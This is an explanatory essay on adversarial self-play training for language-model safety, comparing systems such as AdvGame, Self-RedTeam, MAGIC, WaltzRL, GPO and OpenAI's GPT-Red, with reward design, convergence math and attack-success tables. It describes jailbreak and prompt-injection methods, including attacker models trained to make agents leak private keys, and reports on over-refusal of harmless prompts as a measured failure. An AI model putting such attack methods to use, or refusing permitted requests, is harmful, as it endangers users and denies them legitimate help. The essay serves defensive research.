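*MAGIC* describes the game as settling into an equilibrium, because the attacker had more and more trouble finding attacks that worked. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, however, no attack would work. In a test on 600 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter defender gave harmful responses to 9% of its own attacker's prompts, according to GPT-4o. An untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time. The difference is only nine prompts and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the trained attacker was playing a best response. Unlucky sampling can't explain the failures in the table either, since those tests set the temperature to zero.

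Training without an attacker shows why a guarantee of safety alone is not enough. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded less often against a 7-billion-parameter defender trained only on plain requests (2.4% in one of the paper's tables, 12.7% in another) than against the full system (19.8%). But that defender answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that look like attacks, while the full system answered 96.8%. When the defender trained against a frozen attacker, 12.7% of attacks succeeded and it answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts. On this test, compared with no attacker, a learning attacker made the defender somewhat easier to attack but much less likely to refuse harmless prompts.

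### What equilibrium means for a critic

The order of moves is different in *RLAC*, where the generator writes first and the critic responds. At equilibrium, the critic can therefore still miss failures in answers that the generator never gives. But the generator is as good as it can be on the training prompts, provided that the critic can find any failure. No critic can make a fully correct answer fail, so a generator with a higher chance of being fully correct would score higher against the same critic, and the current generator would not be at equilibrium.

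Even so, this guarantee is weaker than the defender's. A defender can always refuse, which is safe by assumption, but a generator asked for a biography has no standard response that is guaranteed to be correct. If the best possible generator gets everything right 30% of the time, the equilibrium score is 0.3.

If the critic can't find every failure, equilibrium guarantees even less. Suppose the critic can spot wrong dates but can't spot wrong places. A generator that gets every date right and every place wrong then scores 1, the maximum, in every round. The critic can't lower that score, so the two are at equilibrium even though every biography is wrong. An attacker that can't write certain kinds of prompt leaves a similar gap in what the defender learns.

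## Is the contest really zero-sum?

Liu and colleagues' safety theorem applies to a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta argue that this is the wrong reward for an attacker, and their system, AdvGame, uses a different one. AdvGame's defenders resisted most attacks far better than Self-RedTeam's did, although the new reward may not be the main reason.

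### Winning with nonsense

Paulus and colleagues want the defender to do more than refuse harmful requests. Ideally, it deflects them by giving the user safe information on a related subject. A language model judges the replies. For harmful requests, it is instructed to give 8 to 10 points to an excellent deflection, 3 to 5 to a plain refusal, and at most 2 to a direct answer or unreadable text.

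Suppose the attacker's reward is the defender's score with the sign reversed. A prompt that makes the defender write gibberish would then earn the attacker as much reward as one that draws out instructions for a bomb, and it may be much easier to find. The attacker would learn to cause gibberish, and the defender would get little practice against real attacks.

AdvGame instead swaps the players' goals depending on whether the original request (the seed) is harmful. If the seed is harmful, the defender earns reward for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. If it is harmless, the defender earns reward for complying and the attacker for getting the defender to deflect. The attacker therefore wins by getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. The illustrative scores below are for a harmful request.

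| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's reward, sign reversed | Attacker's reward, goals swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the sign reversed, the attacker would also gain 5 points by turning a good deflection into a plain refusal, which harms nobody.

The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam, whose classifier checks only whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Gibberish is presumably neither. On a harmful prompt, the defender would gain a point for being harmless and lose one for not refusing, so both players would score 0. For the attacker, that is better than the −2 it gets for a refusal but worse than the 2 it gets for compliance. On a harmless prompt, gibberish would count as a proper answer and the attacker would lose. Reversing the sign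 is mainly a problem when the score measures the quality of the reply as well as its harmfulness.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends zero-sum rewards for self-play. Its judge scores how far a reply serves a harmful aim, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are complementary. The paper argues that this keeps training stable and prevents degenerate solutions in which both players' rewards rise together. AdvGame lacks this protection. In an example from the instructions for AdvGame's judge, a vague reply to a question about baking a cake gets about 6 out of 10 for deflection, even though it mentions the oven temperature. A similar half-answer to a harmful request might score fairly well for both players.

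### A round of AdvGame

Like Self-RedTeam, AdvGame takes its seeds from WildJailbreak's plain harmful and harmless requests. The attacker and defender are separate models, and both learn in every round:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed.
2. The judge checks whether each version is faithful, meaning that it keeps the seed's intent. If only one is faithful, it wins. If neither is, the program skips the seed.
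3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version, without seeing the seed.
4. For each version, the judge picks the better of the two replies, by deflection for a harmful seed and by compliance for a harmless one.
5. The judge compares the winning replies to the two versions by the opposite standard. This decides which version wins for the attacker.
6. Direct preference optimisation updates both models on the winning and losing texts, with a KL penalty for each model.

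The judge sees the seed but not the attacker's version of it when comparing replies, so the wording that misleads the defender can't also mislead the judge. The judge compares replies in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one alone. Step 5 uses the defender's better reply, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger opponent than the current defender.

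Copies of the two models generate the prompts and replies. Each copy's weights are a running average of its model's weights during training, and these copies are also the finished models.

### Large gains, with exceptions

GPT-4o graded the fixed sets of attacks in the table. PAIR and GCG are adaptive attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters, usually unreadable, that makes the model comply when added to a request. It needs access to the model's weights.

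| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Successful attacks, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Successful attacks, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
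| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame has a very large advantage on WildJailbreak and PAIR, and the model does only a few percentage points worse on harmless prompts. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 55.5 to 61.3.

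AdvGame has no clear advantage against GCG attacks. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of the game, and the KL penalty keeps their attacker close to ordinary language. They suggest stopping unreadable attacks with a separate filter that rejects improbable text.

The results for Llama are more mixed. The trained defender refused or deflected about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with about 1% before training. Self-RedTeam also did better on DAN. The Self-RedTeam model in this comparison was a retrained version that seems worse than the original. It answered 72.8% of the harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues' own model answered 93.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues used the model that Liu and colleagues had released, so that comparison is fairer.

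### Whether the reward made the difference

AdvGame and Self-RedTeam share a general idea but differ in almost everything else. AdvGame has a different attacker reward, separate models, a larger judge that compares replies in pairs, a different update rule and averaged weights. It also had far more computing time, with each run allowed up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs (768 GPU-hours). Self-RedTeam's runs usually took two to four hours on four H200s (8 to 16 GPU-hours).

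To find out which parts mattered, Paulus and colleagues changed some of them one at a time. The table gives the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that learns only the output format | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores each reply alone | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |
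| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 41.1% | 16.8% | 36.3% |

Testing the argument about nonsense would require giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward while keeping everything else the same, and none of these versions does that.

The results suggest that the swap is not the main cause of the improvement. The attacker in the second row gets no reward for beating the defender, so its goals can't matter, yet its defender still has three quarters of full AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak. The version without averaged weights keeps the swapped goals and does worse than Self-RedTeam on that test. An attacker with a reversed reward could still be worse for the defender than one that doesn't learn to attack at all.

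Paulus and colleagues also trained a version closer to Self-RedTeam. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which reinforces outputs that score above their group's average, and a judge that scores each reply separately. They describe the swapped goals and separate models as its main differences from Self-RedTeam. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against it 22.3% of the time, about half Self-RedTeam's rate, and PAIR's attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time. But because this version differs from Self-RedTeam in its goals, its use of separate models, and its judge, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goals.

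*MAGIC* helps separate the two changes because it uses GRPO and separate models but keeps a zero-sum core. In its tests, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with MAGIC, slightly less often than against the GRPO version of AdvGame. The two papers used different graders, but they measured nearly the same rate for the model before adversarial training (70.1% and 69.6%). A zero-sum reward apparently doesn't prevent a defender from becoming much more robust.

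### Sharing weights between opponents

One argument for separate models is that the two roles can push a shared weight in opposite directions. Suppose increasing a weight makes the model more willing to write about explosives in either role. Rewarding a successful attack then raises the weight, and rewarding a successful refusal lowers it. If the two changes are equal, they cancel out and neither role learns. *MAGIC* calls this a gradient conflict and argues that shared weights make it inevitable. In practice, the two roles have different instructions, so the network can learn to behave differently in each, and the updates to other weights may not conflict.

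Paulus and colleagues have a more practical objection to using one model as both attacker and defender. A model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to release as a defender, because a user might supply those instructions. Separate models also let the researchers start the attacker from a version of Llama without safety training, since the ordinary version refused to write attacks.

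The separate attacker is also useful on its own. Given ten attempts at each harmful request in HarmBench, AdvGame's attacker got at least one harmful reply from the original Qwen2.5-7B for 55.6% of the requests, compared with 61.6% for GCG and 45.0% for PAIR. Unlike GCG, it doesn't need access to the model's weights or a separate search for each request. Against AdvGame's own defender, it succeeded 11.3% of the time.

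None of this measures how much harm sharing a model does. That would require training on the same game with one shared model and with two separate ones, keeping the rewards, judge and update rule fixed.

### A zero-sum core

Self-RedTeam's full rewards don't add up to zero either, because of the smaller rewards for format and faithfulness. *MAGIC* also adds a format reward for its attacker. *DACE* (2026) builds on *MAGIC* and adds a reward for varied attack strategies, to stop the attacker from relying on a few that work.

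Liu and colleagues reply that these extras are best seen as rules about which policies the players may use. Each player must follow its own format. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within these rules, the players compete only over the rewards for harmlessness and correct refusals, so the game is zero-sum. Training can't enforce the rules exactly, so it penalises violations. As the penalty grows without limit, the solution approaches that of the game with strict rules.

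Liu and colleagues say that their theorem applies to this game unchanged, but the proof needs repair because it relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything, and the new rules forbid both. Considering one harmful seed at a time fixes the proof. The attacker changes only how it rewrites that seed, and the defender starts refusing only the harmful prompts on which it was failing. The result covers only harmful prompts that count as faithful versions of some seed, a much smaller set than everything a user might type.

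The penalties also have to be large enough to keep the attacker faithful to the seed's intent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, the attacker kept that intent only about 60% of the time. AdvGame is stricter, since it never ranks an unfaithful prompt above a faithful one.

The argument about nonsense concerns the core reward, so treating the extras as rules doesn't answer it. Adding a rule against nonsense would answer it, and Self-RedTeam's KL penalty and extra fine-tuning already discourage nonsense.

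In theory, no permitted attacker in a zero-sum game can push the defender below its equilibrium score. AdvGame isn't zero-sum, so it lacks this guarantee. Its attacker gets no reward for a prompt that reliably makes the defender write gibberish, so the defender might never learn to handle that prompt. But if the defender gives a best response to every prompt, as the stricter equilibrium requires, it will handle that prompt well whatever the attacker's reward. In practice, the attacker's reward mostly determines which prompts the defender trains on.

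### Training two models to cooperate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the contest between the two models in *The Alignment Waltz*. In their system, WaltzRL, a conversation agent answers the user and a feedback agent helps it improve the answer. Both start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The feedback agent labels the first answer unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the answer needs work, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises the answer once.

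The conversation agent gets 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in that score, so it gets 1 if its advice turns a bad answer into a good one, 0 if the answer stays bad, and −1 if a good answer becomes bad. *RLAC*'s critic, by contrast, earns its reward for finding a real error, whether or not anyone corrects it.

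Zhang and colleagues give this reward only when the feedback agent's labels are correct, because the labels became less accurate without this condition. The feedback agent first learns to label answers while the conversation agent is frozen, and then both learn together. The prompts are a fixed collection of attacks from WildJailbreak and harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench.

The results below include FORTRESS, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in training.

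| System | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, FORTRESS | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Both agents, no training | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
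| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

WaltzRL greatly reduced successful attacks on both datasets. The fall in over-refusal is less certain to carry over to new prompts. Most of the fall was on OR-Bench, where training a single model had almost the same effect, and there was little over-refusal on FORTRESS to begin with.

The content of the advice seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the untrained conversation agent a standard sentence based on the correct label, such as an instruction not to refuse unnecessarily. The agent still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. They suggest that a model needs to know why a suspicious-looking request is harmless before it will answer.

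Training the agents together also helped. When the conversation agent stayed frozen throughout, 8.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded and the system refused 22.4% of OR-Bench prompts. Replacing the reward for improvement with a reward for the quality of the revised answer raised the attack success rate to 11.5% but lowered refusals on OR-Bench to 6.9%.

Unlike Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, WaltzRL needs both models after training, so an attack has to get past both. Each revision the feedback agent triggers takes extra computing time. It triggered revisions for 6.7% of ordinary requests and for less than half of the prompts in the two difficult datasets.

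These results don't show that cooperation works better than competition, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a competitive version of the same system. The two approaches also address different problems. An attacker finds prompts that the defender handles badly, while a feedback agent improves the answers to prompts that someone else has supplied. A system could use both, with an attacker writing prompts against the cooperating pair.

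## Does the training loop converge, and when should it stop?

An equilibrium's guarantees apply only if the models reach it, and two models that keep learning from each other may never do so. This can happen even in a game with only two parameters.

### Two players going in circles

One player chooses a number *x* and tries to make the product *xy* as small as possible. The other chooses *y* and tries to make it as large as possible. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product alone. In gradient training, both players repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction improves their own result. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

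$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y,\qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x$$

From (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and so on around the equilibrium at (0, 0). Each step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, so it takes them slightly outwards. The squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance has grown from 1 to about 1.64. If the players take turns, so that *y* responds to the new *x*, they stop spiralling outwards but never reach the equilibrium, and their distance from it stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

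Now suppose each player also pays a penalty equal to a quarter of the square of its own number. This pulls both numbers towards zero with a strength of 0.5:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,(y + 0.5x),\qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,(x - 0.5y)$$

Each step now cuts the squared distance by 8.75%, and after 100 steps the distance is about 0.01. But the penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With a strength of 0.01, the players still spiral outwards, and the distance after 100 steps is 1.49.

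The KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect because it is close to quadratic for small changes. Changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 60% gives a penalty of 0.020. Changing it to 70%, twice as far, gives a penalty of 0.082, about four times as much. But the KL penalty pulls each model towards its reference model, which is rarely at the equilibrium. If the penalty in the example pulls the players towards their starting point, (1, 0), they converge to (0.2, 0.4), which is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, not of the original game.

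### What the remedies guarantee

The table compares some remedies on the same game after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from (1, 0). The last column applies to smooth convex-concave games, where the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, as *xy* is.

| Method | Distance from equilibrium | What provably converges |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | Nothing |
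| Average of all the points visited | 0.26 | The average, if the steps are small enough |
| Extragradient steps | 0.61 | The latest point, if the steps are small enough |
| Penalty towards zero | 0.01 | The latest point, but to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty |

The penalty does best here because it pulls straight towards the equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance in a real game.

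Averaging works because a spiral passes on every side of its centre. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the last point is 1.65 from the centre, but the average is within 0.01 of it. For language models, averaging the policies would mean keeping every version of the model and picking one at random to write each answer. AdvGame averages the weights instead, which greatly improved its results. The resulting network's behaviour can differ from the average behaviour of those versions, so the theorem about averages doesn't cover it.

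In an extragradient step, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then returns to where it started and uses that gradient to take the real step. In the example, the distance falls to 0.007 after 1,000 steps. Optimistic methods get a similar effect by extrapolating from the last two gradients. AdvGame loosely applies the look-ahead idea by training the attacker against the better of the defender's two replies.

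Regularisation means adding a penalty, as in the example. Nash-MD, which AdvGame builds on, adds a KL penalty to a game in which two language models compete to write the response a judge prefers. Its latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes several successors. IPO-MD links this kind of self-play to a simpler preference-learning method, SPPO drops the penalty, and Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization adds a look-ahead step to get a faster theoretical convergence rate.

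Moving the reference can also remove the penalty's bias. If the players who settled at (0.2, 0.4) make that point their new reference, they next settle at (−0.12, 0.16), which is less than half as far from (0, 0). After ten such rounds, counting the first, the distance is below 0.001. However, each round requires solving the penalised game, which takes more than a single gradient step.

The last remedy is to keep a population of past opponents. In the game of dates and places, suppose that at first the generator is always careful with dates and the adversary always checks dates. The adversary's best response is to check places, and the generator's best response to checking places is to be careful with places. Each side adds its new strategy to its population. In the equilibrium of the game between the two populations, the generator is careful with dates a quarter of the time, and neither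 side has a better strategy to add. This procedure is called double oracle. With exact best responses, it always reaches an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game, but it may have to add every possible strategy first. In a related method, fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far, and those averages also converge to equilibrium in finite zero-sum games. ARLAS does something close to fictitious play with its saved attackers.

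### From tables to networks

For language models, these theorems usually assume *tabular* policies, where training can set the probability of each text separately, like an entry in a table. The average score is then linear in each player's probabilities, which makes the game convex-concave. The score is not linear in a network's weights, and no comparable theorem covers neural networks in general. Training them may go in circles, or stop at a point where no small change helps either player but a large one would.

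An attacker and a defender with tabular policies would be less likely to cycle. In the theory behind *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the defender's best policy on each prompt doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so one could in principle finish training the defender on every prompt before training the attacker.

In a network, however, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, which a proof that treats every prompt separately leaves out.

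### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The *duality gap* measures how far two players are from equilibrium. Write *J* for the generator's average score. For a generator π_G and an adversary π_A,

$$\text{gap}(\pi_G,\pi_A)=\max_{\pi'_G} J(\pi'_G,\pi_A)-\min_{\pi'_A} J(\pi_G,\pi'_A)$$

The maximum is what the best possible generator would score against the current adversary, and the minimum is what the current generator would score against the best possible adversary. In a zero-sum game, the difference between them is the players' *exploitability*, the total they could gain by switching to best responses, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

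In the game of dates and places, suppose both players choose each option with equal probability. The generator averages 1.5, which is the value of the game, and can't improve on that. But an adversary that always checked places would lower the score to 1, so the gap is 0.5. The average score alone would suggest that the players were at equilibrium.

Nobody can search all possible opponents of a language model, so researchers estimate the gap by training new ones. They can estimate the adversary's part by freezing the generator, training a fresh adversary against it, and measuring how far the score falls on new rounds. If the generator scores 0.9 against its old adversary and 0.7 against the fresh one, the adversary's possible gain is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. It could be much more, because a better adversary might lower the score to 0.1. A weak adversary therefore gives only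 a lower bound, and its failure to find an attack is not evidence that none exists. A larger model, more training or several starting points can raise the bound. Training a fresh generator against the frozen adversary gives a lower bound on the generator's part, but the adversary's part matters more to users because it shows how badly the finished model could do.

### GPO's convergence theorem

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version of its method, GPO, converges to a Nash equilibrium. In each round, the defender trains on prompts from the attacker's previous version, and the attacker trains against the defender's previous version. A KL penalty keeps each model close to its own previous version. The attacker also receives a reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

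With tabular policies, each round multiplies the probability of a response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a safe response has a reward of 1, an unsafe one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. A defender that starts by giving each half the time would give the safe response 73% of the time after one round and 88% after two. Because this penalty moves with the model, it only limits the size of each step and doesn't pull the model towards a fixed point. It therefore acts like the step size in the *xy* game, where the latest point spirals outwards and only the average converges.

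The theorem accordingly covers the average policy, and states that its duality gap after *T* rounds is at most a constant divided by √*T*. The experiments differ from the theorem's assumptions in almost every respect:

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Tabular | Llama 2 networks with 7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Every text equally likely | Fine-tuned models |
| Each round | Solved exactly | A fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps |
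| KL penalty | Larger for longer runs | Fixed |
| Result | Average of all policies | Last policy |

In the version published in 2025, Zheng and colleagues say they return the last policy because it is more practical. Starting with equal probabilities also matters because it gives every prompt some probability. An exact solution, unlike training on samples, then improves the defender's response to every prompt in every round, however rarely the attacker sends it.

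The constant in the bound is also very large, since it depends on the number of possible texts. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For prompts and responses of 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the proof gives

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{2\times 100\times \ln 32{,}000}{T}}$$

Bringing this below 0.1 takes about 830,000 rounds. In the experiments, the defender trained for 200 steps per turn and the attacker for 400. The published training curves cover 800 steps, enough for two turns by the defender and one by the attacker. Real training could converge much faster than a worst-case bound, especially from a good starting point, but the theorem gives no reason to expect convergence after so few turns.

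Zheng and colleagues measured attack success rates, not the duality gap.

| Training | Anthropic's red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without a learning attacker | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| GPO without the diversity reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| Full GPO | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

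The contest alone helped only slightly, while adding the diversity reward roughly halved the attack success rate on two of the test sets. This fits the theory, in which an attacker with no reward for variety ends up sending only the prompt that the defender handles worst. The results are good evidence that GPO makes a model safer, but they don't show how close training came to equilibrium.

### The Red Teaming Game

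Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) used populations and measured exploitability in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Their attacker and defender, both based on a 3-billion-parameter model, have three-round conversations. The opening prompt comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A toxicity model gives each reply a positive score if it is harmful and a negative score if it is safe. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

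Each side starts with one model. An iteration then has three steps:

1. A new attacker trains against defenders drawn from the defenders' population, and a new defender trains against attackers drawn from the attackers' population.
2. Both new models join their populations, and the program fills in a table of how every attacker scores against every defender.
3. A solver finds an approximate equilibrium of that table, which sets how often the next models will face each opponent.

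Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, which is fairly small given that average toxicity scores in other tests ranged from roughly −10 to +10. The share of successful attacks fell from 52% to 1% for the opening prompts and ended at about 10% in the later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that the players had reached an approximate equilibrium.

However, their exploitability figure is a lower bound. In the main definition, players can switch only to other mixtures of the models in their populations. An exact solution of the table would have zero exploitability by that definition, so the reported values may also include newly trained models, as the paper's appendix describes for this family of methods. Either way, the values exclude any attack that none of these models learned to write.

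The convergence result relies on a generalised form of fictitious play. It requires the weight on the variety bonus to shrink to zero, the populations to change by ever smaller amounts, and the errors in the best responses to stay under control. In practice, the best responses came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which isn't guaranteed to find them. The rewards also swung back and forth between the two sides during training, and the swings became much less stable when the toxicity model was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000.

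The spread of scores in the table first grew and then shrank, which Ma and colleagues compare to the shape of a spinning top. In this picture of complex games, strategies of middling strength tend to beat one another in cycles, while the strongest ones, at the tip, do not. But the spread could also be wide because some models are better than others overall. Showing a cycle would require, for example, an attacker that does better than another against one defender and worse against a different defender.

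### What a steady win rate can mean

If the generator's win rate stops changing, the models may have reached equilibrium, or the adversary may have stopped learning. If every attack in a group fails equally badly, none scores above the group's average, so an update rule like GRPO gives the adversary no learning signal, even if untried attacks would succeed.

The models may also be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the defender forgets how to resist one attack whenever it learns to resist another, and the attacker switches between them. Each attack could work on 20% of attempts whenever the attacker switches back to it, so the overall success rate would stay at 20% while both models kept changing. Similarly, in the *xy* game with alternating turns, the average product over a full cycle is close to its equilibrium value of zero.

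Two tests can help tell these cases apart. If a fresh adversary soon finds successful attacks, the old one was stuck. If the current defender does worse than its predecessors did against attackers from earlier in training, it has lost some of their robustness. Ma and colleagues compared attackers and defenders from different iterations and found that later defenders were generally harder to attack and later attackers generally more successful, which is evidence against simple cycling. Passing both tests does not prove equilibrium, since the fresh adversary may be too weak.

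The paper's comparison with one-sided training shows that a stable result against one opponent can be misleading. The numbers are average toxicity, so lower is better for the defender.

| | Against the fixed opponent it trained on | Against an opponent trained with populations |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | −9.65 | +7.43 |
| Attacker | +10.02 | −6.90 |

Each model beat the opponent it had trained against and lost heavily to the other. Liu and colleagues' training curves were similarly misleading. Their static defender made better decisions about when to refuse during training than their self-play defender, but the self-play defender was better at resisting WildJailbreak's attacks. A win rate depends on the opponent, so the better model can have a lower win rate.

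### When researchers stop

In practice, most stopping rules have little to do with equilibrium. AdvGame stops after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever comes first, and *MAGIC* stops after 200 steps. Ge and colleagues stopped *MART* when successful attacks became scarce, which could happen because the defender was strong or because the attacker was stuck. The defender still failed on some prompts written by people, which suggests that a stuck attacker was at least part of the reason.

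Generative Adversarial Distillation picks one of its saved checkpoints using an outside score and the length of the answers. This doesn't show that training reached an equilibrium, but it is a sensible way to choose a model, because the latest version of a model trained against a competitor isn't necessarily the best. Chen and colleagues' critic, for example, got worse when it trained against the newest sneaky generator.

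A better rule for an attacker and defender would combine both kinds of evidence. Researchers could save the defender at regular intervals, give a fresh attacker the same amount of training against each version, and keep the version that held up best without refusing more harmless prompts. If later attackers got more training, later defenders would look worse. Researchers would then need to test the selected defender against another new attacker, because choosing the best of many results tends to pick a lucky one. All this takes considerably more work than watching the win rate, which may be why it is uncommon.

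### Critic-and-revise loops without training

Some systems use a similar loop without training. One model writes a draft, a second model has instructions to criticise it, and the first revises the draft until the critic approves or the loop reaches a limit, such as five rounds. The loop changes the draft but not the models' weights, so neither model learns a better policy.

The limit of five rounds is a budget, like AdvGame's 48 hours. The critic's approval shows only that it reported no further problem on that reading. A loop that ends at the first approval therefore gives a bad draft several chances to pass. Suppose the writer can't fix an error, and the critic notices it 80% of the time, independently in each round. The chance that the critic approves the draft within five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if the critic's instructions push it to find fault with everything, the loop can run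 to its limit even when the first draft was correct.

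## Does the trained model withstand adversaries it has not met?

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame made models more resistant to jailbreaks they had not seen in training, though many attacks still worked. In a more demanding test, a new adversary studies the finished model and searches for its remaining errors. Researchers ran such tests on smaller systems years before anyone tried adversarial training at the scale of a commercial model.

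### Early tests with people and Go programs

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. A language model continued passages of fan fiction, and a classifier rejected any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors then wrote passages with injuries that the classifier would miss. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Redwood trained the classifier on the failures the contractors found and had them attack it again.

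After adversarial training, a contractor took 44 minutes to find a failure without the tool, up from 20, and 26 minutes with it, up from 13. On ordinary stories, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%, and adversarial training made no measurable difference to that. Even with so few failures on ordinary stories, a contractor using the tool could still find one in under half an hour.

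*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described an adversary that beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in more than 97% of games. Go ought to be an easier case, because it is a two-player zero-sum game, its rules determine the winner, and the best programs play far better than any human. The adversary played poorly and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by exploiting one weakness: KataGo tended to treat a large ring of its own stones as safe when the ring was about to be captured.

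KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new adversary that beat the updated program in 91% of games. They also tried nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat each adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. The final program did well against the adversaries it had met, but a new one beat it in 81% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The program had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the attack without correcting its general misjudgement of rings.

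### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Both of these defences trained on a narrow set of attacks, so a much larger and more varied set might have worked better. The largest test of that idea so far is GPT-Red, an attacker specialising in prompt injection that OpenAI published in July 2026. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a GPT-5 model.

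According to *GPT-Red*, a round of training runs as follows:

1. The program picks a defender and a task, such as answering email or editing code. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a private key, and one place to put its text, such as a web page or a file.
2. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did, and revises. It can repeat this many times.
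3. The attacker submits a final version. If this breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach, the attacker gets no reward.
4. The defender meets the final version in the middle of its task. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing the task.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites, since a defender can ignore the attack and still fail at its task.

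In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many defenders it had to learn each one's weaknesses. OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models, then tested the attacks that had beaten one model on the other eight. These attacks often failed.

OpenAI also compared learning attackers with frozen ones in a smaller experiment. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests outside their training. Defenders trained against frozen attackers did worse, even when those attackers could try out drafts on the defender. ARLAS had shown no such advantage for a learning attacker on its own, perhaps because its attacks rarely worked even on an untrained agent.

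### The order of events

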